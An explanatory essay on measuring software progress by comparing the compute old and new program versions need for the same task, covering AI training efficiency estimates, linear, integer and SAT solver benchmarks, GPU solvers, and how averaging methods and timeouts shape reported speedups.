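# Measuring software progress by comparing what successive versions need for the same task

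## What a ratio between two software versions measures

One way to measure software progress is to give an old and a new version of a program the same task and compare how much computing each needs. Researchers have done this for optimisation solvers, chess engines, compilers and the training of AI models. The result is a ratio, which people often read as a gain in productivity. AI forecasters are particularly interested in these ratios. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether AI systems that do AI research could make progress accelerate with no extra hardware or researchers. In that model, knowing the rate of efficiency progress would resolve 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together.

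Suppose a delivery company uses a program to plan the routes of 50 vans. The 2020 version takes 100 minutes of processor time to find a plan in which the vans drive no more than 3,000 kilometres in total. The 2025 version, on the same computer and with the same addresses, finds an equally good plan in 10 minutes. The task is planning routes for those addresses, and the resource is processor time. The performance level is the standard both versions must reach, here 3,000 kilometres or less. The efficiency ratio is the amount of the resource the old version needs divided by the amount the new version needs for the same task at the same performance level. In this example, it is 100 divided by 10, or ten.

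The efficiency ratio depends on which resource is measured. A new version that is faster because it keeps more intermediate results in memory may need twice as much memory as the old one, which would make its ratio for memory one half.

### From a ratio to a yearly rate

Write R for the ratio and T for the number of years between the two versions. If the resource shrinks by the same factor every year, that factor multiplied by itself T times must equal R. This gives two formulas:

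- yearly factor = R^(1/T)
- halving time = T / log2 R

The term log2 R is the number of times the resource requirement has halved. For the route planner, R is 10 and T is 5, so the yearly factor is about 1.58 and the halving time is 5 / 3.32, or about a year and a half. A tenfold ratio over 20 years would give a yearly factor of about 1.12 and a halving time of about six years. Both formulas assume a steady pace, so they give the same results whether the tenfold gain came from small improvements over five years or from a single breakthrough in the fourth year.

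The best-known use of this method in AI is *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020). It took AlexNet, an image-recognition neural network from 2012, as the reference version and measured how much training compute later networks needed to match its performance. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. To match AlexNet, a network had to reach 79.1% "top-5" accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, meaning that the right label was among the network's five best guesses for 79.1% of the photographs.

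Hernandez and Brown retrained later networks, mostly from public re-implementations, and recorded when each one matched AlexNet's accuracy. They multiplied the operations per image by the number of images in one pass through the data and by the number of passes. By 2019, the total needed to match AlexNet had fallen 44-fold. The most efficient network, EfficientNet-b0, needed 4 passes where AlexNet had taken 90, and each pass took about half as many operations, so the 44 is roughly 22 times 2. GoogLeNet, from 2014, needed 11 times fewer passes than AlexNet, but each pass took about 2.6 times as many operations, so its ratio was 4.3.

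Hernandez and Brown reported that efficiency had doubled every 16 months, which is the same as a halving time of 16 months. The formula gives 15.4 months (7 years divided by log2 44, which is 5.46). The two figures probably differ because the formula uses only the first and last networks. A straight line fitted to all six networks that held the record in turn, plotted by publication date on a logarithmic scale, gives 15.8 months, which rounds to 16. Hernandez and Brown do not state their method, so this explanation is a reconstruction. The dates affect the result more than the method does. One table in the paper lists the period as six years instead of seven, which would give a halving time of about 13 months.

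A halving time of 16 months corresponds to a yearly factor of 1.68. Over the same seven years, Moore's law, taken as a doubling of hardware efficiency every two years, would have yielded a factor of 11. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, later fitted a statistical model to published ImageNet results and estimated a halving time of nine months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 25 months. That interval corresponds to yearly factors from 8 down to 1.4, so the data fit both very fast and fairly modest progress. For today's language models, the research group Epoch AI estimates progress of several-fold a year, again with very wide error bars.

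The factor of 44 also leaves out whatever progress AlexNet itself represented. Calculating an efficiency ratio requires an old version that can do the task and whose resource use can be measured or estimated, and no earlier system had reached AlexNet's accuracy. OpenAI, where Hernandez and Brown did the work, judged that such new capabilities generally make up a larger share of conceptual progress than the efficiency gains that follow.

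### Productivity and the inputs outside the ratio

*Measuring Productivity* (2001), an OECD manual for statistical offices, defines productivity as a ratio of a volume of output to a volume of input. The old route planner produces one plan per 100 minutes of processor time, and the new one produces one plan per 10 minutes. For a fixed task, then, the efficiency ratio is exactly the factor by which output per unit of that one resource has grown.

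Economists call a measure of this kind single-factor productivity. Multifactor productivity divides output by a bundle of inputs, each weighted by its share of the cost, and the two can lie far apart. Suppose that one route plan has the following costs, at unchanged prices:

| Cost of one plan | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Processor time | €40 | €4 |
| Memory | €10 | €20 |
| Staff who prepare addresses and check the plan | €50 | €50 |
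| Total | €100 | €74 |

Processor time has fallen tenfold, but the total cost of the inputs has fallen only by a factor of 1.35. The table also omits development cost. If the new version cost €260,000 to write, the saving of €26 per plan repays it after 10,000 plans. A company that plans once a day would need 27 years to recover the money, while a vendor with a thousand such customers would need ten days. Data can also be a hidden input. A planner that looks up driving times in a purchased table does less arithmetic than one that calculates them, but somebody else did that arithmetic, and the company pays for it when it buys the table.

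Labour statistics have the same problem. The OECD manual warns that output per worker is "easily misinterpreted as technical change", and gives outsourcing as an example. When a firm buys in work that its own staff used to do, output per worker rises even if neither the workers nor the technology has changed. More machinery per worker also raises labour productivity, and the OECD's later *The importance of MFP for economic growth* says analysts often prefer the multifactor measure for this reason. The single-factor ratio is still valid, and it is the number someone needs when working out how many processors to buy.

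Productivity growth is also distinct from the level of productivity, which is output per unit of input at one date, such as six plans per processor-hour for the 2025 route planner. Growth is the change in that level over time. A ratio of ten describes growth, so two programs with the same ratio can have very different levels. A program that was badly written in 2020 may improve tenfold and still be slower in 2025 than a rival that improved by only 20%. Growth can also slow while the level keeps rising, so a low recent ratio is not evidence that the software is poor.

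### Training compute, loss and scaling curves

For AI models, the resource compared is usually the computation used to train the model rather than to run it. The largest training runs have now probably exceeded 10^26 FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The performance level is commonly a loss or a benchmark score, such as AlexNet's 79.1%. Loss measures a model's prediction error, so lower is better. A language model's loss is high when it gave a low probability to the word that actually came next. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or images with known answers.

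A scaling curve shows how a method's performance changes with the amount of computing it gets. It can be plotted with training compute on the horizontal axis, where each step is a tenfold increase, and loss on the vertical axis. For example, an old method's curve might fall from a loss of 3.0 at 10^20 FLOP to 2.8 at 10^21. A better method's curve might have the same shape but lie one step to the left, reaching 3.0 at 10^19 FLOP and 2.8 at 10^20. The horizontal distance between the curves is the efficiency ratio, here ten, and the vertical distance is the improvement at equal compute, here 0.2 in loss.

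Researchers often multiply the efficiency ratio by the compute used and call the product effective compute. In the graph, a developer who uses 10^20 FLOP with the new method gets the result that would have taken 10^21 FLOP with the old one. OpenAI compared this to adjusting money for inflation, since a fixed amount of compute could accomplish more in 2019 than in 2012.

Researchers now routinely read ratios off such graphs. *LeRoPE* (2026), on a change to how language models encode word order, reports its gain as a "compute multiplier", where 1.2 means that the older method needs 20% more compute to reach the same loss. The number depends partly on how one draws the curve. *LeRoPE* draws straight lines between experiments that are a factor of ten or more apart in compute, and notes that this overestimates the multiplier. A loss curve falls steeply at first and then flattens, so a straight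 line between two points on it runs above the curve and exaggerates how much compute the old method would need.

### The premises behind "ten times as productive"

The step from "the ratio is ten" to "the software became ten times as productive" rests on five premises.

1. The task and its quality are unchanged. A single number usually defines "the same quality", and two versions that agree on it may differ elsewhere. The new route planner might match the old one on total distance and give some drivers much longer days. The essay *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* gives an example from language models. Their prediction error has fallen fairly steadily, whereas the length of text they can handle grew slowly until around 2022 and then shot up, so the apparent rate of progress depends on which of the two one tracks.

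2. The comparison counts the whole cost. Hernandez and Brown counted only the final training run. The designers of EfficientNet used an automated search through many candidate networks, and the compute for that search is not in the 44. Such costs can be most of the bill. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the share of final runs at 9.6% for OpenAI, 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai. If the final run costs 10 units out of 100 and a better method makes it ten times cheaper, the total falls only to 91. Experiments usually get cheaper along with training, so the true saving would probably be larger than that, but nothing guarantees that it comes near tenfold.

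3. Whoever made the comparison used both versions well. AlexNet came within half a percent of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and had its makers stopped there, the 44 would have been 30. In the other direction, a smoother schedule for the learning rate (the size of the steps in which training adjusts a network) often raised the measured efficiency of the newer networks by a factor of two to four. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, found how much a neglected baseline can distort a ratio. They tested optimizers, the rules by which training adjusts a model's parameters, against AdamW, the usual choice. Developers of newer optimizers had claimed speedups of 1.4 to 2 times. Tuning the learning rate alone made a widely copied AdamW set-up up to twice as fast on a small model. Against a well-tuned AdamW no rival was more than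 1.4 times as fast, and for models with 1.2 billion parameters the advantage shrank to about 1.1.

4. The tasks are representative of what people want from the software. Hernandez and Brown found a 61-fold saving in three years for machine translation, a halving time of six months, so image recognition was not typical even of AI. They had also picked tasks with heavy investment and widely acknowledged progress. Tasks picked in that way probably overstate the average. Sherry and Thompson, whose survey of textbooks and research papers Erdil and Besiroglu summarise, found that around half of all families of algorithms had improved little or not at all.

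5. The ratio does not depend on the performance level. If the delivery company had asked for 2,900 kilometres instead of 3,000, the old planner might have needed a week and the new one 20 minutes, for a ratio of about 500. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that an easier or harder threshold than AlexNet's could change the estimated pace by around a factor of ten.

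## Running old and new solvers on the same machine

A new program on a new computer differs from an old program on an old computer in two ways at once, so the ratio of their running times mixes software gains with hardware gains. Researchers separate the two by running both programs on both computers. Suppose the delivery company's route planner needs these processor times for the same plan:

| Minutes per plan | 2020 computer | 2025 computer |
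|---|---|---|
| 2020 version | 200 | 100 |
| 2025 version | 40 | 10 |

Each column holds the hardware fixed and gives the software's efficiency ratio, which is 5 on the old computer and 10 on the new one. Each row holds the software fixed and gives the hardware gain, which is 2 for the old version and 4 for the new one. The total gain is 20, which splits equally well into software and hardware gains of 5 × 4 or 10 × 2. The extra factor of two that moves between them comes from running the new version on the new computer, where it can use something the old computer lacks, such as a larger cache (fast memory next to the processor).

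Solvers, programs that search for solutions to mathematically stated problems, have the longest record of such comparisons. Linear programming finds the values of continuous variables that minimise or maximise a linear function under linear constraints. It can find, for example, the cheapest fuel blend that meets every quality limit. Integer programming also requires some or all of the variables to be whole numbers, such as a number of vans. SAT solving looks for true or false values for the variables of a logical formula that make the whole formula true, or shows that none exist.

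### CPLEX from 1988 to 2004

Robert Bixby founded the company behind the commercial solver CPLEX and later co-founded its rival Gurobi. In *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (2012), he estimated that between 1988 and 2004 better algorithms made CPLEX about 3,300 times faster at linear programming, while machines became 1,600 times faster. Over 16 years, algorithms therefore improved by a factor of 1.66 a year and machines by 1.59, enough to halve solving time about every 16 and 18 months respectively. Multiplying the two totals gives a combined speedup of 5.28 million, which assumes that the new algorithms would have gained as much on a 1988 workstation as on a later PC.

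The 3,300 also depends on which algorithms were compared. For the new side, Bixby ran all three algorithms that CPLEX came to include on each test problem and kept only the fastest time. The old side used only primal simplex, according to Bixby (2022), in *Linear Programming*. Primal simplex moves from corner to corner of the region of permitted solutions, improving the result as it goes. Dual simplex starts from a point that would be optimal except that it violates some constraints, and then repairs the violations. Barrier methods travel through the interior of the region.

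Taking the fastest makes a large difference because the best algorithm varies from problem to problem. On one airline's fleet-assignment problem, CPLEX 3.0 needed 27,765 seconds with primal simplex, 1,400 with barrier and 273 with the best form of dual simplex, all on the same workstation. On another airline's crew-scheduling problem, dual simplex was the slowest of the three in a more recent test, at 416 seconds against 26 for barrier. Users do not know in advance which algorithm will be fastest, but they can run all three side by side and stop when the first one finishes. This takes three times the processor time of the fastest algorithm, and counting that time would cut the 3,300 to 1,100. The higher figure is right for someone with idle processors who cares only about waiting time, and the lower one for someone who pays for every processor-minute.

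Adding an algorithm is an improvement in software, but the oldest algorithm, primal simplex, also became much faster. *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (Bixby, 2015) reports a test in which successive versions of CPLEX used primal simplex on the same PC to solve a production-planning problem with about 1.6 million variables. The 1988 version took 29.8 days, the 1997 version 1.5 hours and the 2003 version 59.1 seconds. The speedup from 1988 to 2003 was about 43,500-fold, which is 13 times the average gain, so the problem was far from typical.

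Progress was also less steady than a yearly factor suggests. Bixby found no significant improvement in linear-programming algorithms between 2004 and about 2015, then a roughly threefold gain on large problems over the next seven years.

### Integer programming, version by version

In late 2007, Bixby recompiled twelve versions of CPLEX, released between 1991 and 2007, to run on identical machines. He ran each version on about 1,900 real-world integer programs, with a limit of 30,000 seconds (a little over eight hours) per program. He then compared every version with its predecessor by averaging the ratios of their solving times over the programs that at least one of the two had solved. Multiplying these averages gave a total speedup of more than 29,000 times.

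Two releases stood out. CPLEX 3.0 was nearly 5.5 times as fast as the version before it, mainly because dual simplex had matured. CPLEX 6.5, released in 1998, was more than ten times as fast as its predecessor. Its developers had gone through some thirty years of published theory, almost none of which had reached commercial solvers, and implemented as much as they could. A solver's speed can therefore jump decades after the research behind the improvement was published.

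Bixby extended the series with Gurobi, whose first version performed about as well as CPLEX 11. By 2015 the combined software speedup had passed 1.1 million, a factor of 1.8 per year. He estimated that 2015 software on a 1991 machine would be about 400 times faster than 1991 software on a 2015 machine. He seems to have calculated this figure rather than measured it, and it implies that machines had become nearly 3,000 times faster.

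Chaining versions together in this way has a weakness, because each link uses a different selection of problems. The resulting 29,000 is a projection that nobody has observed directly. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) cites a direct comparison of the 1991 and 2007 versions that found an average speedup of only 68 times. The time limit probably explains much of the gap. The 1991 version solved just 15% of the problems within 30,000 seconds, so 68 is probably too low if the rest were counted as taking exactly that long.

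### The SAT "time leap"

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, filled all four cells of the two-by-two with actual runs. Their old machine was a 1999 PC with a 467 MHz Pentium III processor, and their new one was a 2019 server with a 2.6 GHz Xeon. They chose 200 problems that were neither trivial for new solvers nor hopeless for old ones, and allowed 900 seconds and 512 megabytes of memory for each. The solvers solved this many:

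| Solver | Year | 1999 machine | 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 1996 | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff | 2001 | 48 | 71 |
| siege | 2003 | 37 | 93 |
| Average of the old solvers | | 53 | 80 |
| Glucose | 2016 | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL | 2019 | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 | 2019 | 77 | 195 |
| Average of the new solvers | | 94 | 191 |

New solvers on the old machine solved an average of 94 problems, while old solvers on the new machine solved an average of 80. Counting problems solved by at least one solver, each group of three solved 124. Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware.

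The other two cells show how much hardware and software progress depend on each other. Changing only the machine added 27 solved problems, and changing only the solvers added 41. Changing both added 138, about twice the sum of the separate gains. MapleSat19, which won the 2019 SAT Race, was the best solver on the new machine but the worst of the three new solvers on the old one. Fichte and colleagues suspect that heavy tuning for modern hardware is part of the reason. The hardware gain also depends on the solver used to measure it. Moving to a machine twenty years newer let siege solve 56 more problems, but Grasp only three more.

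The experiment counts solved problems because a speedup requires two running times. Old linear-programming solvers usually finish eventually, even if it takes a month, so Bixby could divide one time by another. But Grasp on the 1999 machine left 127 of the 200 SAT problems unsolved, and nobody knows how long they would have taken. Calculating a speedup would mean assuming a time for each of them, as Bixby did in his integer-programming test by using the time limit. Counting solved problems avoids this, but a count cannot be converted into an efficiency ratio or a yearly rate. A solver that already solves 195 of the 200 problems also has almost no room to show further progress.

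The choice of solvers probably favoured the old team, which included a solver from 2003 and left out weaker ones such as satz (1998). Satz solved only nine problems even on the new machine. The memory limit worked against that team because it left most of the new server's 128 gigabytes unused, but a trial with a one-gigabyte limit made little difference.

### An early survey of six domains

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, had earlier gathered evidence on SAT solving, game playing (chess and Go), factoring large numbers, physics simulation, operations research and machine learning. The aim was to learn how quickly AI might improve once its intelligence depended on better algorithms. Grace concluded that software gains had been roughly 50 to 100% as large as hardware gains. This makes most sense as a comparison of doublings. If hardware speed doubled ten times, better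 software added the equivalent of another five to ten doublings. On that scale, Bixby's linear-programming result is about 110%, slightly above the range.

Most of the survey did not use a two-by-two comparison. Some data, such as SAT competition results, came from fixed hardware. For other data, Grace removed an estimate of the hardware's contribution from the overall progress. The software figure then depends on which program the hardware estimate fits. In the route-planning example, dividing the total of 20 by a hardware factor of 2 leaves 10 for software, while dividing it by 4 leaves 5.

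Grace also warned that people tend to report on the algorithms that improved fastest. The physics examples came from a report that argued for funding such simulations. In SAT competitions, solvers improved by 5 to 15% a year, whereas studies that picked their problems afterwards found much faster progress. The range of 50 to 100% is therefore probably too high for algorithms in general.

### Solvers that cannot run on the old machine

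Sometimes researchers cannot test one of the four combinations of old and new solvers with old and new machines. Koch and colleagues found that current solvers would not run on the 32-bit computers of 2001, so they measured the hardware gain with old code alone and got a factor of about 20. Solvers written for graphics processors (GPUs) are a harder case, because their developers chose the algorithm to fit the hardware.

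A GPU has thousands of small cores that carry out the same instruction on different data. Huang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) explain in *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* that simplex and barrier methods rely on calculations with sparse matrices, in which most entries are zero, and that these calculations are hard to spread over so many cores. GPU solvers therefore often use primal-dual hybrid gradient (PDHG), whose main step is to multiply a matrix by a vector. According to *cuPDLP+* (2025), this line of work has influenced several commercial solvers and NVIDIA's open-source solver cuOpt. GAMS (2026), which makes modelling software, lists GPU options for COPT, Gurobi, HiGHS and Xpress.

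One can approximate the missing cell by running the same kind of algorithm on an ordinary processor. Mittelmann (2019), in *Benchmarking Optimization Software*, a set of slides updated in March 2026, gives results for 65 linear programs:

| Solver | Hardware | Average seconds | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPT, conventional version | Ordinary processor | 25.3 | 65 |
| PDLP, based on PDHG | Ordinary processor | 421 | 50 |
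| cuPDLPx, based on PDHG | H100 GPU | 41.1 | 61 |
| cuOpt | H100 GPU | 22.4 | 62 |

PDLP, which uses the new PDHG algorithm, took about 17 times as long as COPT on an ordinary processor. On a GPU, the same approach came within a factor of two of COPT's time, and cuOpt was slightly ahead. Comparing the solvers only on an old machine would therefore have hidden the value of PDHG, which comes from how well it suits GPUs.

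These figures somewhat overstate the GPUs' performance. Mittelmann's *Latest Progress in Optimization Software* gives a time limit of 15,000 seconds for ordinary processors and 1,000 for GPUs, so a failure on a GPU adds less to the average if unsolved problems count at the limit. The solutions may also differ in quality. Huang and colleagues put the typical tolerance of GPU solvers at around one part in 10,000, while Gurobi's developers say the usual industry standard is one in a million.

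In *Using GPUs to Solve LPs*, the developers Touretzky, Luce and Torres Sanchez ran both barrier and PDHG on ordinary processors and GPUs. On a timetabling problem, PDHG beat barrier on both kinds of hardware, and the GPU improved PDHG by about 63%. The GPU improved barrier by 50% over one ordinary processor but by only 7% over a faster one, so the hardware gain depended heavily on which processor was used as the old machine. On a mining problem, barrier beat PDHG on all the hardware. PDHG spent most of its time in "crossover", a clean-up step that turns an approximate answer into an exact corner solution. In Gurobi's internal collection, PDHG beat the default settings on only 72 of 2,633 models. Touretzky and colleagues point out that this collection favours the older methods, because people seldom build models that existing solvers cannot handle.

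An older GPU can also serve as the old machine. GAMS's *Expanding the Focus* (2026) scores solvers on how far their best solution so far is from the optimum, averaged over ten minutes, so lower is better. On one small GPU, the GB10, a new version of cuOpt cut the score from 0.0887 to 0.0426, a factor of 2.1 from software alone. Moving from the old version on an H100 to the new version on a B200, a newer and larger GPU, cut it from 0.0651 to 0.0383, a factor of only 1.7. If the B200 is at least as fast as the H100 on these problems, the new software must have helped less on large GPUs than on the small one. In the SAT result, by contrast, better hardware made the new software's advantage larger.

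The largest problems don't fit in an old machine's memory, so no ratio can be calculated for them. Deza, Dey and Van Hentenryck (2026), in *Distributed Linear Programming on GPU Clusters at Extreme Scale*, used eight GPUs to solve a linear program with 1.185 billion variables and 6.3 billion nonzero coefficients. At eight bytes each, the coefficients alone take up about 50 gigabytes, while the 1999 machine in the SAT experiment had 1.5 gigabytes of memory.

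### Solver progress in 2025 and 2026

GPUs have caught up with ordinary processors in linear programming but have not made them obsolete. *Visualizations of Mittelmann benchmarks* ranks the GPU solver cuOpt first in January 2026. COPT on an ordinary processor took 1.2 to 1.5 times as long, depending on the averaging method, but solved all 65 problems, while cuOpt solved 97%. Choosing the fastest solver for each problem would have been about three times as fast as using cuOpt throughout, so Bixby's rule of taking the best of several algorithms would still raise the measured gain considerably.

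In integer programming, GPUs are good at finding solutions but much weaker at proving that no better one exists. In October 2026, GAMS ran all the solvers on one type of machine, and cuOpt found a valid solution for 232 of 233 problems, more than any other individual solver. It proved optimality for only 86, compared with 128 for the open-source solver HiGHS. The comparison was not quite even, since cuOpt apparently ran with 20 processor threads and most of the others with 10, as GAMS (2026) noted the following month. On 50 competition problems, a team at ZIB, a research institute in Berlin, cut the average gap to the best solution from 19.6% with ordinary processors alone to 8.8% by adding GPUs.

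Conventional open-source solvers have changed little on the standard set of 240 integer programs. In Mittelmann's tests, HiGHS solved 159 in 2023 and 162 in the latest run, while SCIP went from 137 to 136. The commercial solver COPT rose from 212 to 219. The processor and the order of each problem's rows and columns also changed between the two runs, so differences this small are weak evidence that the solvers themselves changed. Reordering can affect results greatly. In late 2025, the solver OptVerse was about 12% faster than COPT. When Mittelmann shuffled the rows and columns again, which leaves the mathematics unchanged, and reran the test, OptVerse took 72% longer than COPT. Updates to the solvers may explain part of the reversal, but OptVerse's developers may also have tuned it to the earlier version of the test.

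Public results no longer cover the solvers with the longest histories. According to Mittelmann's *Benchmarks for Optimization Software*, CPLEX and Xpress left the benchmarks after a dispute over Gurobi's advertising in 2018, and Gurobi's results disappeared in August 2024. GAMS tests CPLEX and Xpress but publishes their results only in a pool with COPT's, because licence terms restrict comparisons. Outsiders therefore cannot use these benchmarks to extend Bixby's series.

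## Averaging ratios over many tasks

Two versions of a program have a separate efficiency ratio for every task both can do, and these ratios can differ enormously. On the production-planning problem in Bixby's test, the 2003 version of CPLEX was about 43,500 times as fast as the 1988 version. *Real Time Applications* (2009), a set of slides, gives times for the same two versions on a beef-processing problem with roughly 300,000 variables. The old version took 4.4 seconds and the new one 0.7, a ratio of about six. Both started from the solution to a nearly identical problem, which left less work for the new version to save. Any single figure for the progress between two versions is an average of such ratios and depends on which kind of average is used.

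### Three averages of the same ratios

Suppose the delivery company tests two versions of its route planner on three tasks:

| Task | Old version (minutes) | New version (minutes) | Efficiency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town | 16 | 1 | 16 |
| City | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| Region | 30 | 120 | 0.25 |
| Total | 66 | 131 | 0.50 |

The arithmetic mean of the three ratios is 6.1, so the new version looks about six times as fast. The ratio of total times is 0.50, so the new version takes about twice as long to finish all three plans. The geometric mean, the cube root of 16 × 2 × 0.25, is 2.

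Inverting the ratios can also reverse the conclusion drawn from their arithmetic mean. Dividing the new version's times by the old version's gives 0.0625, 0.5 and 4, with a mean of about 1.5, so the new version seems to need about 50% more time than the old one. This happens because a ratio can rise far above 1 but cannot fall below 0, so a few large values outweigh the small ones. *Choosing the Right Mean*, a textbook supplement, gives an example in which each of two computers comes out 5.05 times as fast as the other, depending on which one is the reference.

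Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, recommended the geometric mean for averaging ratios because it avoids this contradiction. Swapping the route planners changes the geometric mean from 2 to one half. Geometric means also multiply across versions. If version B has a mean ratio of 2 over version A, and C has a mean ratio of 3 over B on the same tasks, then C's mean ratio over A is 6.

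The geometric mean is the only average that multiplies across successive updates, provided that the average treats all tasks alike and that the average of identical ratios is that same ratio. Suppose a first update improves three tasks by factors of a, b and c, a second improves them by b, c and a, and a third by c, a and b. Each update has the same average, M, because only the order of the factors differs. After all three updates, every task has improved by a × b × c, so the overall average must be abc. If averages multiply, then M³ = abc, so M is the cube root of abc, which is the geometric mean.

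### The objection from total time

Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, replied that the geometric mean is consistent but "consistently wrong", because it is not proportional to the time a computer spends on its work. A company that plans one town, one city and one region a day would wait twice as long with the new route planner, even though the geometric mean of the ratios is 2. It would halve its waiting time only if it planned 15 towns for every region.

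With three or more versions or machines, there may be no workload at all that matches the geometric means. Smith's own example has three computers and two programs:

| Seconds | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| Program 2 | 1,000 | 100 | 20 |
| Total | 1,001 | 110 | 40 |
| Geometric mean | 31.6 | 31.6 | 20 |

By geometric mean, computers 1 and 2 are equally fast and computer 3 is 1.6 times as fast as either. If someone runs program 1 a hundred times for every run of program 2, computers 1 and 2 do take equally long, at 1,100 seconds each, but computer 3 is the slowest, at 2,020 seconds.

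The two sides disagree less than it seems, since Smith notes that Fleming and Wallace also accept adding up the raw times. That is the right method for anyone who knows their own workload, but someone estimating the progress of a whole field has no such workload, and the slowest tasks dominate a simple total. Koch and colleagues list nine integer programs solved with old solvers on an old machine and new solvers on a new one, with speedups from 33 to 43,725. One problem accounts for 97% of the old solvers' total time, so the ratio of totals is about 6,500. The arithmetic mean of the speedups is about 6,800, the geometric mean about 565 and the median 209. The geometric mean is therefore a reasonable way to describe typical progress, as long as nobody reads it as the time a user will save.

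### The shifted geometric mean

The geometric mean gives every halving the same weight, whether a solving time falls from an hour to half an hour or from 0.02 seconds to 0.01. Few users care about the second kind, and timers can barely measure it. Solver researchers therefore often use a shifted geometric mean. They add a constant s, the shift, to each of the n solving times, take the geometric mean and subtract the shift again:

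shifted geometric mean = ((t1 + s) × (t2 + s) × … × (tn + s))^(1/n) − s

They calculate this mean for each version and divide one mean by the other. With a shift of one second, a drop from 0.02 to 0.01 seconds counts as an improvement of only 1%, while a drop from an hour to half an hour counts as almost 50%.

The result depends on the size of the shift. In the route-planning example, the ratio is 2.0 with no shift, 1.7 with a shift of one minute, 1.04 with ten minutes and 0.63 with a hundred. As the shift grows, the result approaches 0.50, the ratio of total times. A shifted mean is therefore a compromise between the unshifted mean and the ratio of total times, and a published speedup is hard to interpret unless the shift is also reported. The result also depends on the machine, because a shift of one second has a larger effect when every run is faster.

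### When the old version never finishes

If the new route planner needs ten minutes for a plan and the company stops the old one after 24 hours, the timeout gives only a lower bound of 144 for the ratio. Researchers can leave out tasks that time out, but the new version has probably gained most on these, so the average comes out too low. They can also enter the time limit as if it were the solving time, or enter a multiple of the limit as a penalty.

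Koch and colleagues calculated how much the choice matters on MIPLIB 2017, the standard set of 240 integer programs. They compared the same old and new solvers under different rules and got these speedups:

| Time limit | Timeout counted as the limit | As 10 times the limit | As 100 times the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 37 | 226 | 1,374 |
| 24 hours | 335 | 1,647 | 8,125 |

They concluded that a researcher can inflate the speedup almost at will. This is clearly true of the penalties, which are invented times. The 335 is more meaningful. Every run that timed out would have taken more than 24 hours, so 335 is roughly a lower bound on the average speedup for this set of problems. But the true average may be far larger, because some of the old runs might have lasted for centuries. It would then mainly reflect how many problems in the set the old version could not solve in a practical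 amount of time.

Sometimes the starting date determines whether a ratio can be calculated. In January 2008, researchers published a linear program called zib03 with 29 million variables, which no solver could solve. In April 2009, CPLEX solved it in 139 days. Later solvers, on a machine with 88 processor cores, needed 16.5 hours. Koch and colleagues describe this as "infinite progress in the first year", followed by a 200-fold speedup within ten years.

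Setting a minimum difficulty also raises the average. Koch and colleagues cite a comparison of the 1997 and 2002 versions of CPLEX on 758 integer programs. The mean speedup was about 12 overall, but 528 on the problems that had taken the older version more than 27 hours. Developers do concentrate on hard problems, but part of the difference is probably a selection effect. Problems on which the old version was very slow include many on which it was slow only by chance, and almost any other solver would be faster on those. Selecting problems on which the new version was slow would bias the average downward.

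### Solvers from 2001 and 2020

The study by Koch and colleagues illustrates how these choices combine. They compared two "virtual best" solvers, imaginary programs that always pick the fastest real solver for each problem. The old one combined CPLEX 7, Xpress 14 and, for linear programs only, MOSEK 3, all from 2000 to 2003. The new one combined 2019 and 2020 versions of CPLEX, Gurobi and Xpress, plus MOSEK and COPT for linear programs. All solvers used their default settings.

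The linear programs came mostly from Mittelmann's benchmarks and from MIPLIB 2017, with the whole-number requirements removed. The integer programs came from the 2003, 2010 and 2017 editions of MIPLIB. Koch and colleagues left out problems that the new solvers could not solve within six hours. They also left out those that the old solvers finished in under ten seconds and the new ones in under one, because their timing was too imprecise. The old solvers had 24 hours per problem on a modern computer. For the problems that both sides solved, the averages are shifted geometric means with a shift of one second:

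| | Linear programs | Integer programs |
|---|---|---|
| Problems tested | 60 | 339 |
| Solved by both sides | 56 | 105 |
| Speedup from software | 9 | 50 |
| Speedup from hardware | 20 | 20 |
| Combined speedup | 180 | 1,000 |
| Yearly factor from software | 1.12 | 1.22 |

Even the hardware figure is an average of different ratios. Koch and colleagues ran unchanged CPLEX code on 16 network problems and got a shifted mean of 1,146 seconds on a Pentium III and 56 seconds on the new machine, a speedup of about 20.5. When they kept the new machine's other cores busy, its mean rose to 121 seconds, which would cut the speedup to about 9.5. In a separate test with a barrier method, the speedup on individual problems ranged from 16 to almost 47.

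The software ratios vary far more. On one integer program, the old and new solvers took about the same time. On others, the old solvers needed up to 6,000 seconds and the new ones a second or less.

Taking the fastest solver for each problem matters as much here as it did in Bixby's linear-programming test. In tests for the 2010 edition of MIPLIB, the three main commercial solvers had roughly equal average times, but on a single problem the fastest could be 1,000 times as fast as the slowest. The virtual best therefore represents the state of the art better than any one product. The method also favours the new side, because it takes the fastest of three integer-programming solvers for the new side and the fastest of two for the old.

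Some of the 50-fold software gain also comes from parallel computing. The new solvers could use either one or eight processor threads, whichever was faster, while the old ones mostly used one. The hardware tests measured the speed of a single thread, so the software figure includes the gain from extra cores, although developers had to redesign their solvers to use them.

The largest omission, by contrast, lowers the measured speedup. The factor of 50 covers only 31% of the integer programs. Of the 240 problems in MIPLIB 2017, the old solvers could not solve 149 within a day. (The study elsewhere gives 156, but the accompanying 62% matches 149.) The new solvers finished 123 of those 149 in under ten minutes, and their geometric mean time for all 149 was 104 seconds. Dividing a day by 104 seconds gives a speedup of 830, but Koch and colleagues rejected that calculation as misleading and reported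 the newly solvable problems separately.

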